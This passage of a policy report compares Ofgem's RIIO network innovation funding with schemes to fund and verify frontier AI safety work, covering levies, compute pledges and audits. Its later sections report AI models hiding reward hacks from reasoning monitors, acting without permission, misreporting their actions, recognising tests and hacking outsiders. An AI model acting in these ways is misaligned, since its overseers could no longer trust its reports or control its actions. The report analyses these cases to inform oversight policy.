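Citizens Advice's *Capturing the findings on consumer impacts from Low Carbon Networks Fund projects* describes the fund's results as hard to navigate and compare. People in the industry were more positive. Of Pöyry's respondents, 70% thought the fund had met its aim of sharing lessons, and none thought it had failed. Pöyry found that companies shared the results of large projects well and those of small ones less well, and that nobody was bringing together the lessons from different projects.

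In 2016 Ofgem proposed making companies report their plans for using each new method, what it cost to roll out, and their reasons if they decided not to use it. Nine years later, for Citizens Advice's *Making Innovation Count*, researchers read the documents for 75 projects in the Network Innovation Allowance and the Strategic Innovation Fund. They found that most allowance projects stated clear aims but often left out what a reader would need to judge the results:

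- Only 40% gave a breakdown of their costs or funding.
- More than 60% of completed projects were vague or incomplete about what would happen next.
- Only a third of recently completed projects included the required statement of net benefits.
- More than one in five did not explain what value they had delivered.
- Every project listed lessons learned, but few of the lessons were specific enough for another company to use.

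The missing benefits statements are the most serious finding, because Ofgem requires them. A company may reasonably not know yet whether it will use an innovation, but it should know that it has to submit a statement. Some projects were also still listed as "live" long after they had ended.

Companies reported better on their Strategic Innovation Fund projects. They gave the total funding for all of them and a detailed breakdown for most, and they often explained why they had stopped a project early. But they reported outcomes for only half of the completed projects. Citizens Advice attributed this largely to the reporting template, which does not ask companies to compare their results with their original goals. Adding that comparison to the template should be easy.

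The difference between the funds is probably due to closer supervision of Strategic Innovation Fund projects. Small projects don't need the same checks as large ones, but customers are paying for a great many of them. The National Audit Office counted about 1,000 allowance projects by November 2019. Citizens Advice reviewed only 75, so its percentages may not hold exactly for the rest.

A review of documents can establish whether a company has published what it should, but not whether its claims are true or the project was any good. A company could complete every form for a useless project, and a badly documented project might have changed how its engineers work. But unless the company reports costs and outcomes, nobody outside it can tell whether a project was useful.

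Innovate UK has reached similar conclusions from its work on the Strategic Innovation Fund. It says that some companies treat reporting as a formality and do not report their outcomes honestly. For RIIO-3, it is introducing a new template for cost-benefit analysis with minimum standards of evidence, and large projects will have to keep a log of what they learn. *Additional NIA funding for the final 2 years of RIIO-ED2* (Ofgem, 2025) shows that Ofgem was still looking for better ways to track the benefits of innovation under the allowance.

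### Would the companies have done it anyway?

A project can save far more than it costs and still be a poor use of customers' money if the company would have paid for it itself. To measure additionality, an evaluator must estimate what would have happened without the funding (the counterfactual).

Pöyry deducted 20% of the benefits as its estimate of what would have appeared without the fund. The figure came from discussions with academics, who thought the distributors had been doing very little innovation before the fund. For a highly innovative company, the academics would have put it at nearly 100%. To check whether 20% was reasonable, Pöyry compared it with the benefits from connecting small generators, most of which it expected would have been connected anyway. The deduction equalled about two-thirds of those benefits, so Pöyry was in effect assuming that almost none of the other benefits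 would have appeared without the fund.

The distributors' own figures support the part about generators. About 17,000 megawatts of small-scale generation was connected to their networks while the fund was running, and they attributed only 700 megawatts, or 4%, directly to the fund's projects. There is no similar check on the other benefits.

The National Audit Office concluded that it was unclear to what extent projects would have gone ahead without the fund. It accepted that this is always difficult to estimate, but criticised Ofgem for not requiring a more advanced method. It also noted that Pöyry had to rely on benefits that the companies reported. In 2020 Ofgem had still not commissioned a detailed independent evaluation of the RIIO-1 funds, although it had looked at some of the allowance schemes.

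The 20% is little more than an informed guess, but the fund would have covered its costs unless about 80% of the benefits would have happened anyway. That threshold uses Pöyry's lowest estimate, discounted at 3.5%, and counts only savings on the original companies' networks. We can therefore be fairly confident that the fund was worthwhile for the country as a whole, provided that the companies' forecasts were roughly right, but much less confident that it was worthwhile for customers. In Ofgem's cautious test, which assumed that 50% of the benefits would have happened anyway, customers did no better than break even unless innovations spread.

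Research spending offers some evidence that does not depend on forecasts. According to the National Audit Office, electricity network companies cut their research and development significantly after privatisation. Pöyry estimated that the distributors were spending less than £10m a year in total before the fund began. Their other research spending stayed fairly level while the fund was running, so they do not seem to have used the fund's money to replace it, which suggests that most of the projects were additional. However, most of that other spending came from the Innovation Funding Incentive, the older scheme, so these figures are weak evidence of what companies would do with their own money. They also do not suggest that five years of funded projects had persuaded the companies to spend more of it.

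People in the industry generally thought that the fund had made a difference. In Pöyry's survey, which had only about 44 replies, 53% of respondents (23 people) said that the projects would not have happened without the fund, 22% (ten) said that it had sped them up, and 17% (seven) thought a small number might have gone ahead anyway. The 22% matter because speeding up an innovation is worth less than creating it. If a company would have adopted an idea in 2020 and the fund brought that forward to 2016, the fund produced four years of savings, and a forecast that counts the savings from every year up to 2031 is much too high.

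Additionality is probably a bigger concern for the Strategic Innovation Fund if Innovate UK is right that companies favour projects close to their normal work, because companies have most reason to pay for those projects themselves. Innovate UK adjusts the £31.3bn for the quality of the analysis and for how well the project is going, but neither adjustment addresses this concern.

An evaluator could run a better test by finding out how many projects rejected by the Strategic Innovation Fund went ahead without its money, and how far they got. By January 2026 companies had made 127 unsuccessful applications to the fund, for projects that would have cost it £203m. Rejected projects are likely to be worse on average, so the fairest comparison would be between those that only just met the experts' minimum score and those that only just missed it. The evaluator would also have to check who paid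 in the end. Scottish and Southern Energy failed to win Low Carbon Networks Fund money for a project on Shetland, but the project went ahead after Ofgem changed the company's licence and adjusted its allowed revenue.

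## Whether the model could fund frontier AI safety work

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply RIIO to AI, so the comparison here rests on analogy. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety work is the research, testing, monitoring and safeguards intended to prevent severe harm from those models. Like network innovation, it mostly benefits people other than the company that pays for it, so companies will probably do too little of it if left alone.

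Ofgem can make customers pay for innovation because of how the networks are owned and regulated. Frontier developers differ on every point:

| What RIIO relies on | Energy networks | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed monopoly | One company in each area | Several companies compete for the same customers |
| Captive customers | Households cannot switch | Customers can switch, use several models or download a free one |
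| A regulator that sets revenue | Ofgem fixes it years ahead | Companies set their own prices and change them often |
| A charge on every bill | Everyone connected to the grid pays | Many people use AI without paying |
| A fixed location | Cables and pipes cannot move | A company can train a model in one country and sell it in many others |

Some scholars think that the first two differences are temporary.

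### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that the AI industry has the structure of a natural monopoly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out that argument and then rejects it. Training a frontier model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as the model gains users. A company with many users can also collect more data from them, improve its model and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before the industry consolidates, for example by regulating prices or building a public alternative.

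The formal test compares the cost, C, of one company supplying a quantity Q with the cost of two companies splitting it into Q₁ and Q₂. The market is a natural monopoly if:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. For OpenAI, they use a speculative figure of $1bn to train GPT-5, perhaps $5bn to answer ChatGPT users' questions, and expected revenue of over $13bn in 2025. On those figures, one company could serve all these users for $6bn, while two companies, each with its own model, would spend $7bn in total. One company is still cheaper, so the market meets the formal condition. But competition adds only 17% to the cost, whereas a second set of cables in every street would nearly double the cost of the wires.

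The answer changes if research counts as a fixed cost. Frontier developers are losing money, mainly because of research and growth, according to Goldstein and Salib. If each of the two companies also had to spend $10bn on research (an invented figure), competition would add 69%.

Their better argument is that latecomers don't have to spend that much. OpenAI spent over $100m training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much stronger model for just over $5m. The $5m leaves out DeepSeek's research, but others can now copy the result without repeating that research. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. They think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mostly by training them on problems with checkable answers.

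For now, the evidence supports Goldstein and Salib. Prices have fallen quickly and new companies have entered the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Their share may grow, though. Low-cost imitation also does more to protect customers than to prevent concentration at the frontier, where Goldstein and Salib themselves count only about four companies.

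In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, Bryson gives another argument that AI companies are utilities, based on their size and worldwide reach. On that view, governments have reason to regulate them even if they compete, but it doesn't follow that a regulator should set their prices.

### Paying for outputs would require price regulation

To copy RIIO's price control, a government would have to set how much revenue each developer could collect, so that a regulator could raise or lower that amount according to the safety work the developer delivered.

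A frontier AI regulator would also have to forecast costs. If training costs halve every eight months, the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls to about 1/180 of its starting level over five years. An allowance that was right at the start of a five-year control would be far too generous by the end. Much smaller forecasting errors raised shareholders' returns in RIIO-1. The regulator would also have only a handful of companies to compare, all pursuing different strategies.

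Goldstein and Salib think utility-style regulation would be a "disaster" for AI even if the industry were a natural monopoly. A utility regulator has to decide which improvements are worth paying for, and they argue that nobody can forecast which approaches will work. They would prefer to do nothing about market power for now. The forecasting problem is a strong argument against setting developers' prices, but it doesn't apply to a charge that funds safety research without controlling prices.

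### A levy and an open competition

An innovation fund needs only a compulsory charge and someone to choose the projects. A government can impose such a charge on a competitive industry, as it already does with taxes.

**Illustration (invented figures for the AI fund).** Frontier developers sell £10bn of AI services a year to customers in a group of participating countries.

| Feature | AI safety fund | Strategic Innovation Fund in RIIO-3 |
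|---|---|---|
| Levy base | £10bn of sales to customers in the participating countries | Network charges |
| Levy | 1% of sales, or £100m a year | About £100m a year on average |
| Running costs | £5m, leaving £95m for projects | Customers pay these too |
| Who can lead a bid | Anyone | Network companies and NESO, the system operator |
| Contribution | 25% of project costs from developers, nothing from universities or non-profits | Normally 10% |
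| Results | Published, and free for any developer to use | Published, and other networks can copy them without paying royalties |

If outside bidders won £65m and developers won £30m, the developers would add £10m of their own, and the fund would support £105m of work a year. It could pay in stages, as the energy fund does.

Letting outsiders lead bids would avoid a weakness of the energy funds, which is that a network can turn down an idea that doesn't benefit it. But outsiders with grants might still need a developer's help. Just as a new type of electrical transformer has to be tested on a network, some safety experiments need access to the inside of a frontier model or to a version that the developer hasn't released. The rules would have to make developers provide that access on standard terms, with protection for trade secrets. Otherwise developers could still block the most useful projects.

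Publication would need exceptions too. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards could help the people the safeguards are there to stop. The fund could share such results only with developers and government testers.

The levy could use a different base. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a bill in the US House of Representatives would tax AI companies on either their revenue or their tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A fixed charge per token would quickly become too high or too low. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, which replaced o3 within months. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would have risen from 1% of the price to 8%.

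A charge on revenue adjusts automatically, but it misses developers that mainly use their models internally or give them away. A charge on computing power would cover those developers. However, based on Epoch AI's estimate, companies other than the leading developers would probably pay more than half of a charge on all AI computing power.

### Who would bear the cost

Ofgem decides how much network customers pay for innovation, whereas competition would determine how much of a levy AI developers could pass on to their customers. A 1% levy would add about 20p to a £20 monthly subscription if the developer passed on all of it. Developers could do so fairly easily if all their rivals paid the levy too. If customers could switch to a good free model outside the scheme, shareholders would have to absorb more of the levy.

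Thin profit margins make a levy on revenue harder to absorb. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which each leading AI company earns $10tn a year in revenue but, because of fierce competition, only $100bn in profit. A 1% levy on revenue would take all of that profit unless prices rose, so customers would pay almost the whole amount. A levy on profits would raise nothing from companies that lose money, as frontier developers do today.

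A developer could also respond by cutting something else, and the effect on safety depends partly on what it cuts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a developer that divides its computing power ("compute") between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI models more powerful. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI models. Taking compute from customers is the better option if they stand to gain a lot when the period of rapid development ends. If they would gain less, the best policy takes some from capability research as well.

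In Gan's baseline, safety work done mostly early and at customers' expense cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. The initial risks and the rate at which research reduces them are assumptions, so the results are not evidence that a real fund would do as well. They suggest, however, that a fund could be worthwhile even if it didn't slow capability research. A levy in money lets the developer choose what to cut, so a government that wanted slower capability research would need another policy.

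### Companies that could leave

If a country charged developers for having their offices or data centres there, they could avoid the levy by moving. A charge on sales to customers in the country would apply wherever the developer was based. A developer with £1bn of annual sales in the participating countries would owe £10m a year, and could avoid it only by giving up those sales. That would not be worthwhile in a large market, but a developer might delay its products in a small one, particularly if it feared that other countries would copy the levy.

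Collecting from a foreign company is harder. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registration scheme that could help, although its purpose is to give governments information. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before selling them in a country, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered one. Foreign developers would then have to register to reach those buyers. A government could make paying the levy a condition of registration, much as Ofgem attaches conditions to a network licence.

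Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would remain a problem because there may be no sale on which to charge the levy. The fast imitation that Goldstein and Salib describe makes this worse, since free models could match what frontier developers were selling about six months earlier. Developers paying the levy would fund safety research on capabilities that companies outside it would soon have. Those companies could use the published results but would not be required to.

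Bryson proposes treaties that willing governments could join and leave quickly. Companies would pay each region according to the data, customers and infrastructure it provided, and members would boycott or penalise companies that broke the rules. Bryson admits this is ambitious. A few large markets with similar levies would achieve much of this with less diplomacy.

### Work that developers would not do for themselves

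Developers already have reasons to do some safety work, because a model that ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files is a bad product. After pausing some of its frontier training in August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure applies only to the model use that OpenAI monitors (Heath, 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*), but the cost is still substantial, and OpenAI took it on without a levy. If a fund had offered to pay for the monitoring, it might have paid for work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

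The best candidates for funding are projects that would benefit the public a lot and the developer only a little. Suppose a new way of testing models costs £10m to develop and is worth £3m to the developer and £30m to everyone else. The developer won't pay the full £10m. It would go ahead if it had to contribute 25% (£2.5m), but not if it had to contribute 50% (£5m). A high contribution screens out work that the developer would have done anyway only if the judges can also recognise work that needs more help.

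Energy networks can share good ideas without losing customers because they serve different areas, but a frontier AI developer that publishes a method for making models more reliable could lose customers to rivals that use it. Developers may therefore seek funding for projects with little commercial value and keep their more valuable work private. That is a reason to give most of the money to outsiders, who wouldn't lose customers by publishing.

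ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from an American advocacy group, deals with additionality by rewarding growth in spending. Developers would get a 25% tax credit for safety and security research if they spent more on it than in the previous year, published the findings and maintained a public safety policy. The proposal doesn't make clear whether the credit would cover all the spending or only the increase. If a developer raised its spending from $100m to $120m, the credit would be $30m in the first case and $5m in the second.

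Either version would use each year's spending to set the threshold for the next, so a developer would have a reason to raise its spending slowly, much like the ratchet effect in price controls. The credit would also be worth little to a company with no profits to tax, unless the government paid it in cash. The list of qualifying research is broad and includes data privacy and human-AI collaboration, so developers could count a good deal of ordinary product work.

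### Money that already exists

The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the closest thing to an open competition for safety projects. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK government announced the project in July 2025 with over £15m from public bodies, companies and philanthropists. The total has since reached £27m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

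The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, a far lower share than in the energy fund's latest Discovery round. Many of the rejected proposals may have been poor, but a larger fund would have many proposals to choose from.

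Ofgem's two RIIO-3 innovation schemes will provide about £150m a year. OpenAI gave £5.6m of the Alignment Project's £27m. Its contribution was less than 0.1% of the 2025 revenue that Goldstein and Salib report for the company. A 1% levy on that revenue would have raised about $130m from OpenAI alone.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has more to spend. Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience". This money is shared between four areas: the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation also expects to spend over $1bn across its programmes within a year and eventually $25bn on resilience and medical research, but it hasn't said how much will go to model safety. Even a tenth of the $1bn would be several times the Alignment Project's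 total. But the foundation could stop giving this money, some of which might pay for independent checks on OpenAI.

Companies have also promised computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker account, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

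One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by 2023. At 5% a year, if the company's compute had grown tenfold by the final year, the team would have received 0.5% of the total that year even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full. If developers instead paid a levy to a separate fund, they would find it much harder to take the money back at a quarterly budget meeting.

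Better figures are starting to appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own data in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is one company's estimate for one week, and it excludes the compute used to serve customers.

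In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a LessWrong post, ptd (2026) proposes a fixed minimum share, asking developers to commit 25% of their compute to safety before their models reach 205 on the ECI, an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd takes the 25% from the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes on safety. This is a weak basis, because the right share for AI depends on what the extra compute would achieve. ptd defends the figure mainly as an achievable first step.

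A required share also depends on what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks. They would count as capability research any project that also makes models more capable, and they acknowledge that the line is hard to draw. In their example, capability research takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%. A developer could raise the 4% considerably by reclassifying projects without changing the work. A levy on revenue would raise money without anyone having to classify research, but the fund's judges would have to classify it when they chose projects, before anyone tried to check whether the work had made a model safer.

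Most proposals to tax AI companies so far have had aims other than funding safety work. The House bill would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a tax on its own industry, also to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and announced $200m for research on AI's economic effects (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). At least one frontier developer therefore accepts a levy in principle, but safety work would have to compete with support for unemployed workers for the money.

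## Whether a regulator could verify frontier AI safety work

A government running a research fund only has to check that the researchers did the work, but if it rewarded developers for safety the way RIIO rewards networks for reliability, it would have to check that their models had become safer. Nobody has a reliable way to do that yet, although a regulator could check many smaller things.

### What a regulator could count

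When Ofgem pays for fewer power cuts, it has a written definition of a power cut, each network's past figures, 14 networks to compare, long records of what fails, and an estimate of how much customers value an uninterrupted supply. A regulator of AI developers could try to pay for activities such as testing, for measured properties such as a low rate of incidents, or for the absence of a catastrophe.

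| What Ofgem has for power cuts | Activities (tests run, audits passed) | Measured properties (incident rates, share of activity monitored) | Outcome (no catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Easy to write | Possible, but open to dispute case by case | Easy for extreme cases |
| Baseline | Company records | A short history, which each new model makes less relevant | Zero every year |
| Comparable firms | A handful | A handful, with different products | A handful, all with the same record |
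| Failure data | Doesn't show whether the activity prevented anything | Some incidents and near misses | None |
| Price | Cost of the work | Cost of the work; the value of the harm prevented is a guess | A guess |

Activities are the easiest thing for a regulator to verify, but it learns the least from them. It can check whether a developer ran 500 tests before a release, what they cost, and whether an auditor signed the report. It can't tell from the count whether the tests were hard or whether anyone acted on the results. A developer paid per test would also have a reason to write many short, easy ones.

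Incident rates are closer to what the public cares about, but a developer that monitors more of its AI's activity will find more incidents. Suppose a company monitors 20% of what its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) do and records 10 serious incidents. The next year it monitors 80% and records 30. If the monitored work is typical and the monitors miss nothing, the true number fell from 50 to about 38 while the reported number tripled. A regulator that charged a penalty for each reported incident would punish the company for improving. Power cuts are easier to count because customers report them.

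Companies would also argue about which incidents should count. Ofgem has a numerical rule for excluding severe storms, but an AI regulator would have to decide whether an incident came from the model itself or from how someone had set it up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. According to the list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. If a large payment had depended on the classification, Anthropic would have had a reason to defend its first account.

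Paying for the outcome itself avoids these arguments but gives developers very little incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a government pays each developer £100m for every year without a catastrophe. A developer with a 1% annual risk expects to receive £99m, and one with a 0.1% risk expects £99.9m. Cutting the risk by 90% is therefore worth only £0.9m a year to the developer, which wouldn't pay for much safety work. A penalty has a different problem, because a catastrophe could easily cost more than the developer could pay.

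### Why the asset risk metric does not carry over

Ofgem's asset risk metric multiplies the probability of a failure by its cost. Engineers estimate that probability from large numbers of similar assets, and the metric would be hard to apply to AI safety without a comparable source of data, although it seems an obvious model because Ofgem designed it for rare, expensive failures.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 similar transformers fail in a year, a failure rate of 2% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. Engineers can adjust the rate for age and condition to forecast the next year's failures, then compare the forecast with what happens. The comparison will show whether the forecast was badly wrong on average, even though it will be wrong about many individual transformers.

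Now take loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. No catastrophe of this kind has ever happened. If five developers have each run frontier models for four years, that makes 20 developer-years with no catastrophe. Suppose the annual risk for each developer is p, and that the years are independent. The probability of such a clean record is:

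(1 − p)²⁰

The probability of a clean record stays above 5% until p, the annual risk per developer, reaches about 14%, so by the same 95% standard the record cannot rule out an annual risk of one in ten per developer. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years, or 600 years with five developers.

Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the same thing is being tested every year. A transformer installed in 1990 works much like one installed in 2020, but a new frontier model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls them an aspiration. It warns that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power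 will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Without failure data, developers have to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) on eight claims. One is that there is "very unlikely" to be severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each of these alone leads Anthropic to conclude only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

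Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they don't share a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could affect more than one piece of evidence. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make both the old and the new test results look better than they should.

A regulator would also have trouble putting a monetary value on a "very unlikely" catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost £1tn, a one in 1,000 chance of it comes to R£1bn in Ofgem's risk pounds, and a one in 100,000 chance comes to R£10m. Many people would call both chances very unlikely, but the reward for removing the risk would be a hundred times larger if the regulator chose the first. The regulator could not use a record of past failures to settle which probability was right.

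### Three recent measurements

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its models had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

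A payment for low risk would therefore have rewarded Anthropic largely for having models that could not yet do much harm. Anthropic would have lost the payment as its models became more capable, even if it had done more safety work. A government that wanted to slow AI development might like that incentive, but it would not be paying for safety research.

Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This limits what anyone can learn from a low-risk result. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's risk is high. Suppose also that the developer's assessment gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After a "low" result, the regulator should reduce its estimate only to about 16%, however carefully the developer carried out the assessment.

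METR called the review "relatively lightweight". It relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outside auditor who had read only the published report would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

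METR has also examined Anthropic's argument about a different danger, that AI could automate research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, with far more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

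A threshold is a poor basis for payment if the company and a well-informed reviewer can't agree whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. It may have learned something that justified the change, but nobody could adjust the payments to match, the way Ofgem adjusts its asset risk targets, while the difficulty of the threshold is in dispute.

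*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a measurement that stopped working once it affected a model's training. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

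According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the AI model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the AI model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the final 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A regulator that paid for a reduction in hacking-related words would have paid for a 61% improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

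This was a small run outside any product, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where it could not reach the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it would be an equally good reason for a regulator not to pay for clean transcripts.

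OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

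OpenAI gave up a product launch because its new model did worse on alignment tests than the previous one. This is good evidence that such tests can detect something worth knowing. A regulator could ask every developer for the same comparison before each release.

OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and marked the results, and no payment depended on them. A scheme that paid OpenAI to run tests would have paid in full even if the model failed, while one that paid for passing would have given it a reason to pick easier tests or train the model on material close to the questions. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A regulator would need new tests that the developer had not seen to know whether such a model is more honest or has only learned to do well on the existing ones.

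### Evidence that only insiders can see

Citizens Advice could challenge Ofgem over RIIO-1 returns because it could build its own model from published data. Its estimate was open to dispute, but the data gave people a basis for debating it. Outsiders have much less information about AI.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where they might have disagreed.

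A government could demand the evidence and keep it confidential. The regulator could then assess the work, but the public would have no way to check its decisions. Regulators are sometimes too generous, as in RIIO-1, and one that gave a developer £20m on secret grounds would find it hard to show that it had not been. Rivals and consumer groups could hardly appeal against a decision without seeing the basis for it.

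Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing. Cotra says that developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, that no developer's claims cover all the important questions, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks companies and outside investigators should concentrate on producing more evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

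That would help scientists outside the companies form their own views, and let developers copy one another's safety methods closely enough to test them. It would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators. The argument is persuasive, though the redactions in METR's own November assessment show how much a developer's commercial interests can limit what is published. Ofgem had to define a power cut before it could set a target for power cuts, and AI safety still lacks such definitions for most of what matters.

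### What the law requires so far

American states have started to require some of the records a regulator would need. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers, describes both laws. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

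After several years, the incident reports could provide a baseline and some failure data. They would be far more useful if developers also reported how much of their models' activity they had monitored, because the number of incidents means little without that figure.

Published frameworks are weaker evidence because developers write their own. If an auditor finds that a developer has followed its framework, that is useful to know, but the framework may not have required much. Ofgem was in much the same position when Western Power Distribution met commitments taken from its own business plan.

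A developer can also have more than one safety document. In the list, Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main safety policy, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the framework was necessary for flexibility. That is a fair point while methods are changing every few months, but a developer could pass an audit of only the weaker document and still break the promises that the public had heard about.

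New York can fine a company up to $1m for a first violation. OpenAI would take in that much in about 40 minutes, based on the 2025 revenue Goldstein and Salib give. For companies this large, the laws rely much more on embarrassment than on money, as the voluntary repayments under RIIO-1 did.

Congress might override some of these rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, would have replaced significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

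### Private verifiers and resident supervisors

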